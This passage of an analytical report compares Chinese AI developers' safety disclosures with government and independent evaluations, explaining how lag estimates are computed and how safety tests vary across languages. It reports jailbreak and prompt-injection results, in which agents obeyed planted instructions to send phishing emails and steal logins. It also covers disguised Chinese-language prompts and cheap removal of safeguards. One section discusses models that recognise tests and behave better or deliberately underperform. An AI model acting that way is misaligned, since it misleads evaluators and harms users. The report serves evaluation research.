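This is a kind of threshold, but it rises each time an American company releases a stronger closed model. Moonshot can then release a stronger open one, whatever harm it could do. The comparison also treats open and closed releases as equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws, but anyone can run a downloaded model without registering. Moonshot argues that gradual open release lets more defenders inspect their own software, including old code that specialists rarely examine.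 That is a serious argument, but a score on a hacking test cannot settle it because the test does not measure how much defenders gain.

Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API immediately and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company's testing mattered most for its effect on training, before the launch. To produce a model without the hacking ability, Moonshot had to find the source of that ability early, and a test of the finished product would have come too late.

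### The disclosures compared

| Question | DeepSeek R1, *Nature* paper | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Concordia AI report | Alibaba Qwen3, technical report | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harmful content, jailbreaks | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control, manipulation | No dangerous abilities | Cyber | Cyber |
| Version | With and without the service's filter | The 0813 version, with and without guardrails | Does not apply | GLM-5.3; some claims cover several GLM models | Release version and one without the cuts |
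| Tester | DeepSeek | Concordia AI, for a fixed fee | Does not apply | Z.ai and security partners | Moonshot |
| Elicitation | Jailbreak prompts | Attacks adapted to the model's answers; no retraining | Does not apply | Two hacking benchmarks; partners' methods unclear | Source code, a hint and three attempts |
| Threshold | None; comparison with rivals | Comparison with rivals and human experts | None | Unclear | Stay behind the closed frontier |
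| Effect on release | None; weights already public | Probably none; results came later | None visible | Weights two weeks after the service | Cuts to training data; weights after the service |

Both companies that changed a release did so over hacking. Hacking ability is easier to measure than help with biological weapons because testers can check whether a program runs the attacker's code. Hacking ability is also a selling point. Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only disclosure in the table that covers biology.

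In August 2026, ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and its work includes finding, cleaning and generating training data and checking its quality. Such a department could do useful safety work, since Moonshot's experiment shows that choices about data can affect dangerous abilities. But the department's name and rank are not evidence that ByteDance tests for those abilities.

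### What the AI Safety Index measures

The best-known outside assessment of these companies is the AI Safety Index, in which experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grade developers from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and the American companies xAI and Meta received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The gap between the top three companies and the rest was wider than the gap between the weakest American and Chinese developers.

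The index penalises companies for what they have not published. When the Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with the EU's code, it listed DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud throughout as having no public safety framework. A company that tests thoroughly in private would get the same entry as one that does not test at all. The institute acknowledged in the July 2025 edition that publishing such policies is less customary among Chinese companies, and that they rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them.

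The grades are still fair, because customers and foreign governments cannot rely on a policy they have never seen. But a low grade is evidence of poor transparency and only weak evidence that a developer's models are dangerous. The grades also predate the release of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI.

Western developers would struggle with some of the six questions too, especially the one about thresholds. In the frameworks that the institute reviewed:

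- OpenAI did not explain how it had defined its thresholds, or clearly connect them to particular tests.
- Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN weapons. It kept a list of the abilities that concerned it and shared the list only with selected organisations.
- Meta withheld the details of how an attacker could carry out each of its threat scenarios, for security reasons.
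- xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty, but a model could lie in almost half of the cases on the relevant benchmark and still meet it.

Some safety information has also come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

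The leading Western companies are still well ahead on disclosure, because they name the dangers they test for and commit in writing to a response. But a Chinese negotiator could fairly object to a baseline that requires Chinese developers to publish precise thresholds when few Western developers have. One possible compromise, based on Anthropic's private list, is for developers to publish that a test exists and how its results affect release, and to show the sensitive details to a tester they trust.

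### Why Chinese developers disclose so little

**Regulatory focus** is the best-supported explanation. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that their regulators mainly care about content. Developers have limited staff and will naturally assign them to the compulsory content test, because failing it can keep a product off the market. This explains the lack of biological and loss-of-control tests better than it explains the lack of published results. It cannot explain why Z.ai and Moonshot did more than the rules required.

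Many Chinese developers point to scarce computing power. Nearly every AI researcher Lawfare's writers met in China complained about it, and several people told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls make laboratories more likely to cut corners on testing. The shortage is real, and leading Chinese founders cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) believe it leaves the country about two years behind the United States.

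A shortage of computing power is a good explanation for shallow elicitation, because long tests with agents use a lot of computation, but a poor one for leaving out the model version, the number of attempts or the threshold, which take none to report. Testing a finished model also usually takes much less computing power than training one, and Moonshot found enough for a comparison version as well as the tests. Those who make the argument also have an interest in it, since the request that Graylin and colleagues heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists.

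These companies give away their weights, so they have less commercial reason to hide their test methods than to hide a bad result. In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and Cheung and Wang expect the government to require security reviews for the most capable open models. Reporting a strong hacking score could therefore make it harder for a developer to release its model abroad. But Z.ai used such scores to attract customers, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

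The draft controls probably did not prompt Moonshot's cuts. The draft came out about a week before the launch, and Moonshot would have needed to remove the data much earlier.

Some testing by Chinese developers remains unpublished. Moonshot must have been tracking its models' hacking ability for some time to see it rise during post-training, and Z.ai's security partners presumably gave the company more than a pair of benchmark scores. When a developer publishes no results, readers therefore can't conclude that it ran no tests, or that it ran them and the model passed. A foreign evaluator could ask to see the dated protocol and results in confidence. A developer that had done the work could produce them quickly without revealing its weights or training methods.

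## Testing Chinese open-weight models from outside

Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, foreign governments can test them without the developers' cooperation. CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, one of them with UK AISI. These evaluations fill some of the gaps in the companies' own disclosures. The most quoted result is how many months Chinese models trail American ones, which depends heavily on which tests are used.

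### How the testers work

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics. Without this check, testers could mistake a badly configured copy for a weak model.

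Hosting the model privately also keeps the test questions from the developer, which could otherwise find them in its service's logs. However, the results may not apply to Z.ai's own service.

For comparison, CAISI used Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the capability tests, it had access to non-public versions of the American models without the filters that normally surround them. All of the models kept the refusals that their developers had trained into them.

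To elicit the models' capabilities, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and gave every model the same agent software and budget. On most agent tasks, the limit was 500,000 or 1 million "weighted" tokens, a count that gives little weight to text the model rereads. Small details can affect scores; GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for them.

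For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and tested the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a private server. This is a fair comparison of what someone misusing the models would face, but CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. A government tester could easily afford to make one, since removing a model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

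The last step is to report the uncertainty. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 with a standard error of 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8 with a standard error of 5.4. The difference is much too small to rank the two models. Mythos Preview scored 80.1, clearly ahead of both.

### The evaluations in order

| Published | Chinese model | Tests | Main comparison |
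|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks; censorship | Modest gain over DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks; cost | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks; hijacking; safeguards | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
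| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Exploit development; simulated network | Well below the newest US models |

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In simulations, agents that obeyed such instructions sent phishing emails and stole login details.

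Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores in those two areas are more mixed. Both models solved 40% of CyBench challenges, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi scored 50.5 and DeepSeek 36.7. On one mathematics test, Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5. CAISI also found that Kimi's censorship varied widely by language.

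The figure of "about 8 months" comes from CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro closer in overall ability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro almost matched the best American models in mathematics, but it solved 44% of PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, although CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

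GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

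GLM-5.2's protections held up better than DeepSeek's had in 2025. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded, and GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so they are not evidence that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a pathogen.

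UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

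UK AISI acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its methods to them. When it repeated the short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. This is evidence that the lower limit had not distorted the comparison.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, one week after its launch. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, so the testers probably used a hosted version. They said they ran only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

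In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Its one success would still have crossed the example cyber red line given earlier, even though K3 was far behind the American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

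American testers have also examined at least one later Chinese model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. NIST rated the same model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Mythos Preview was five months old at the time, so the developer's result implies a shorter lag than CAISI had found for V4 Pro in May. The developer competes with Z.ai, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the model's abilities unless it hoped for restrictions on Chinese models.

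### How test scores become months

CAISI's lag estimates use item response theory, a method from human testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The general formula for the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The term a, called discrimination, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. CAISI sets a to 1 for every task, so tasks differ only in difficulty.

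For the V4 Pro report, CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

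To express this in months, CAISI looks for when the best American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. It also draws a trend line through each country's record-setting models and compares the two lines.

An invented example shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Suppose all tasks on a public benchmark have difficulty 0 and all tasks on a private one have difficulty 1. The best American model has an ability of 1.8, and the American frontier has been rising by 0.1 a month. According to the formula, the American model solves 86% of the public tasks and 69% of the private ones. A new Chinese model solves 80% and 40%.

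With the public benchmark alone, the Chinese model's ability is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. The American frontier was at that level about four months ago, since (1.8 − 1.39)/0.1 is 4.1. With both benchmarks weighted equally, the best estimate is the ability at which the two predicted scores add up to the actual total:

1/(1 + exp(−θ)) + 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − 1))) = 0.80 + 0.40

Solving gives an ability of about 0.93, which the American frontier reached almost nine months ago. Including the private benchmark more than doubles the estimated lag, although the Chinese model is the same. An ability of 0.93 predicts scores of 72% and 48%, neither of which matches the model's actual results. A single ability number poorly describes a model that is strong on some kinds of task and weak on others.

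Such an uneven profile may arise because the developer trained the model on the public questions, or on very similar ones, or because the private tasks require a skill the model lacks. CAISI's own results are a reason to be cautious about the first explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 44% of PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same, with 73% and 41%. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

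The equal weighting of domains matters too. V4 Pro did worst relative to GPT-5.5 on PortBench, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. These are three of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4 Pro, but they carry about half the weight because the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on the seven non-cyber benchmarks that CAISI ran on both. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, a model four months newer. GLM-5.2's better results on the hacking challenges explain some of the difference. CAISI's list of results for GLM-5.2 also leaves out ARC-AGI-2, and the change in tests may explain some of the difference too. The drop in the lag from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China caught up by two months.

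### Estimates from independent testers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a much shorter lag than CAISI did in the same period. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The leading open models in its data were Chinese.

Epoch AI's data also show how imprecise a lag measured in months can be. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. An analyst could choose either as the closest match. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from below GPT-5's score to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out the same month.

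Estimates of the lag also vary by subject. In the autumn, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber tasks and placed it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, a Mozilla report put the general lag of Chinese open models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

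All these estimates of the lag fall between about four and eight months. A reader can be fairly confident that the best Chinese open models were several months behind the best American ones in 2026, but not that the lag was eight months rather than five.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested both dangerous abilities and safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark, which prevents a precise comparison between the two models.

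CAISI could avoid this problem because American developers gave it versions without filters. Without such access, an independent researcher can measure a Chinese open model more thoroughly than a closed American one. SaferAI's result does not necessarily contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, because CAISI's 30 requests, unlike SaferAI's, stated a harmful purpose. In CAISI's exploit-development tasks, which stated no such purpose, GLM-5.2 was as compliant as it was in SaferAI's tests.

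### Are the evaluations fair?

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the test when it published the V4 Pro results. A Chinese developer that disputes its score cannot check whether the tasks were sound or the grading correct. This matters because the private tests account for much of the gap between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's.

The case for private tests is still strong, because public questions can enter a model's training data even if nobody intends to cheat. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so CAISI does not control all of the private material. CAISI could answer more of the criticism by publishing questions it no longer uses, or by letting an expert both sides trust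 inspect the rest.

The choice of comparison models affects how large a gap looks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% on the joint assessment, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers did not name. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had finished an assessment in which GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on the same benchmark, so K3 would have looked fairly close if compared with that model.

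Comparing K3 with the newest models is a reasonable way to measure how far it is from the frontier, but readers need to know which models those are and how the tests were set up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so even scores from the same benchmark in the same month are not perfectly comparable.

CAISI's cost comparisons are more open to criticism. In 2025, it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model. The technology site Tom's Hardware then wrote that American models in general cost around 35% less to run.

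To compare costs with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar cyber ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. CAISI's filter is useful for a customer who wants the cheapest adequate American model, but it is misleading as a general measure of the price difference because it removes the expensive models before the comparison.

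Critics also question whether CAISI can be neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed China falling further behind, whereas an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI's mandate gives critics good grounds for suspicion. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, lists among its tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

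However, several of CAISI's findings favored the Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American companies, also placed the Chinese models months behind. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public parts of the tests, which makes these evaluations easier to check than most tests of closed American models. Readers still have to trust the evaluators on the private tests and the choice of comparisons.

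Officials have made stronger claims than the testers. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. In November 2026, by contrast, the chairmen of the two House committees cited NIST's finding on Z.ai's model and warned that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber and other critical areas.

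Chinese state media also choose which measures to report. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap of 3% and a lag of several months can both be true, because scores bunch together near the top of easy benchmarks. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics test, but GPT-5.5 was 39 points ahead on the hacking challenges.

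These political uses make it harder for Chinese testers to accept American results, especially since a Chinese regulator has accused other countries of inventing test reports to discredit Chinese models. But political use doesn't make the measurements wrong, so a Chinese laboratory could accept CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 and still reject Lutnick's conclusion.

A model's lag behind the frontier also doesn't measure how much harm it can do, because a model that is months behind can still be good enough for a criminal to use. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

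### When models recognise a test

Both American and Chinese models sometimes notice that they are being tested, as Apollo Research found with Claude 4.6 and Concordia AI with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a safety test, a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will make its safeguards look stronger than they are. In a capability test, a model that deliberately does worse will look less able than it is. The estimated lag of Chinese models behind American ones will then be too long if the model is Chinese and too short if it is American. Evaluators can correct for these errors only if they know how often each model recognised the test and what it did as a result.

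Private tests such as PortBench help because a model cannot have seen the exact questions, but it may still detect that a simulated office or network is artificial. Testers who host an open-weight model can look for signs of this in its full written reasoning and internal activity, whereas developers of closed models often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. CAISI did not report how often GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro mentioned being tested, although it could have searched the logs it already had.

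## Comparing results across languages

When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have called the model relatively uncensored, although in Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

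A gap in test results between languages may reflect a real difference in the model's behaviour or a fault in the test. It can have at least four causes.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation error | A translator changes a name in the task but not in the software tool that has to look it up | Native speakers compare both versions; testers correct the prompt and run it again |
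| Culturally specific question | Copying a certain poem is illegal in one country and legal in another | Replace the question with a local equivalent |
| Uneven safety training | The model refuses a request in English and answers it in Chinese | See whether the gap survives repeated runs, sound translation and human grading |
| Biased automatic grader | A grading model is stricter about Chinese answers than English ones | People grade a sample in both languages without seeing the automatic grades |

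Uneven safety training is the only one of the four that is a property of the model being tested.

### The institutes' joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, has run three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1. According to Korea AISI, it showed that multilingual testing was possible but that testers needed to agree on their methods. The next two tests included Mandarin, although China's institute did not take part.

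In one joint exercise, the institutes tested two open-weight chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). They translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10–15% of English, which was usually slightly ahead. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

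Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages occurred because the model gave a different answer, not because annotators judged similar answers differently. This is good evidence that the annotators did not create most of the gap. The different answers could reflect uneven safety training or poor translation, since a garbled prompt also produces a different answer. In Telugu, the Canadian annotators suspected that the model had misread the prompt in most of these cases.

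Annotators for the Cantonese test judged the responses by the rules that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which had been out of copyright there since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

The other exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. English was only marginally ahead overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, and UK AISI cautions that the pattern was not uniform. When the user's request was malicious, the models behaved safely in these shares of tasks:

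| Model and risk | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, fraud | 56% | 38% |
| Model A, leaks | 34% | 17% |
| Model B, fraud | 44% | 28% |
| Model B, leaks | 10% | 21% |

Some failures had little to do with safety. On harmless tasks that carried a risk of leaking information, Model B passed 12% in English and 48% in Mandarin, mainly because it often failed to finish using its tools in English. Translation also broke some tools. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and a two-percentage-point difference in pass rate is about three tasks.

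The automatic graders were less reliable in Mandarin than in English. In the chat test, the grading model's judgments differed from people's on 10.6% of Mandarin responses. Across all the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was that the grader accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave the harmful advice. In the agent test, the better of two graders disagreed with people on 12% of fraud tasks in English and 34% in Mandarin, and on 20% of leak tasks in English and 52% in Mandarin. These Mandarin figures are hard to reconcile with the same grader's overall disagreement rate, which Seah and colleagues put at no more than 36% in any language. The Mandarin analysis may have counted disagreements differently.

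The two automated graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A comparison that relied on them would therefore probably make English safeguards look too strong and Mandarin ones too weak.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) sets the standard that LLM graders should reach the same verdict on the same content in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that people grade at least a sample in each language and that testers document those people's language skills and expertise.

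The joint tests are a useful model for work with China, but the division of labour would need to change. Singapore led the chat test, ran the models and built the scoring tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises Kenya's position in that exercise because Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A Chinese institute that joined in the same role could improve the Mandarin translations and still have little reason to accept the results.

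### Censorship in different languages

CAISI's score for Kimi K2 Thinking is the average share of party talking points that the model agreed with when asked about a subject. It does not directly measure how often the model refuses to answer. An earlier CAISI test of DeepSeek V3.1 found a smaller gap, with 12% of Chinese responses and 5% of English ones agreeing with misleading party narratives, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI expanded the question set before testing Kimi and warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

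Other testers found almost no difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced nearly the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin.

The two findings may both be right. A chatbot's operator can filter every language in the same way, but downloaded weights come without that filter. The testers also measured different things. Running the same questions on both the service and the downloaded weights would help settle the matter.

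Censorship by language is also a problem outside China. Fortune (2026) reported that the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models with political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. American models sometimes applied those countries' restrictions to users who lived elsewhere.

These results do not measure a model's ability in biology or hacking, but they can distort a safeguard test. If a set of Chinese questions mixes political topics with requests for weapons advice, a model can get a high refusal rate mostly by refusing the political questions.

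### Chinese-language safety benchmarks

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, review the main Chinese benchmarks:

- SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety in Chinese and English.
- CValues tests safety and responsibility by Chinese social norms.
- CHiSafetyBench tests whether models recognise risks and refuse harmful requests.
- ChineseSafe covers local risks and disguised wording, such as words replaced by others that sound the same.
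- JailBench uses jailbreaks adapted to Chinese.

*CSSBench* (2026) argues that most existing Chinese benchmarks use undisguised questions and ignore excessive refusal, so they may overestimate how safe models are. Yang and colleagues' new benchmark, C-SafeQA, strongly supports the point about disguise. They wrote 538 questions and statements and used 21 techniques to turn them into 8,877 disguised versions. When they tested Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5, between 0.93% and 3.35% of the answers to the plain versions were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for the disguised ones.

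Some of the disguises exist only in Chinese. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) collects 1,897 prompts that use tricks such as splitting characters into their parts or spelling words in Pinyin, the Latin-alphabet system for Chinese. These tricks cannot be translated into English, and a test translated from English will not contain them. Automatic graders also miss some disguises. The two kinds of acrostic in C-SafeQA made all seven graders tested worse at spotting unsafe answers.

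None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can help make a weapon or break into a network. Zaghouani and colleagues cover self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and satire, while C-SafeQA covers harmful content as defined by an internal policy. Outsiders can recalculate its scores from the published records but cannot read the full policy. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a Chinese-language safety filter, sorts harms into 31 categories, under headings that closely match those in the national standard for registering AI services. For severe risks, evaluators have to use the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI run.

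A benchmark can at least separate local rules from harms that both sides recognise. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education and labelled each request that a model should refuse as either region-specific or universally harmful. Chinese-developed models did best on safety, with a large lead on region-specific requests and a smaller one on universally harmful requests. Without the labels, a reader could have mistaken a difference in political norms for a difference in protection against serious harm.

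### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across languages if models of equal ability have the same expected score in each language. For every question, a model with ability θ should satisfy

P(correct | θ, Chinese) = P(correct | θ, English)

The same idea applies to safeguards if θ stands for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Two tests can have the same average score and still fail this condition, because some questions became easier in translation and others harder. Testers therefore need to check each question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a procedure with five steps:

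1. Give the same questions to many models in both languages.
2. Estimate each question's difficulty separately in each language, using the kind of model that CAISI uses to estimate how far Chinese models lag.
3. Choose "anchor" questions whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages, and use them to line up the two scales. If the anchors are 0.4 units harder in Chinese on average, subtract 0.4 from every Chinese difficulty.
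4. Calculate how far each remaining question has shifted. A question with a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 2.0 in Chinese has shifted by 1.8 − 0.4, or 1.4.
5. Test whether the shift is larger than chance would explain, allowing for the number of questions tested.

With a shift of 1.4, a model with a 50% chance of answering the English version correctly would have only about a 20% chance on the Chinese one, since 1/(1 + exp(1.4)) is 0.198. Testers would retranslate or drop a question with a shift that large.

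Dhar and colleagues applied the procedure to about 100 open models. On Global MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, 26.1% of the questions they checked shifted significantly between English and Chinese, and the average shift across all the checked questions was about 1.4. Between English and Swahili, 69.1% shifted significantly. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that shifted significantly averaged 48.3% across ten languages.

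They recommend science questions as more stable because the order of difficulty of these questions changed less between languages. Yet their check flagged 45.1% of the science and mathematics questions in Global MMLU, compared with 23.5% of the humanities questions. Tests of virology or chemistry therefore need the same check as tests of other subjects.

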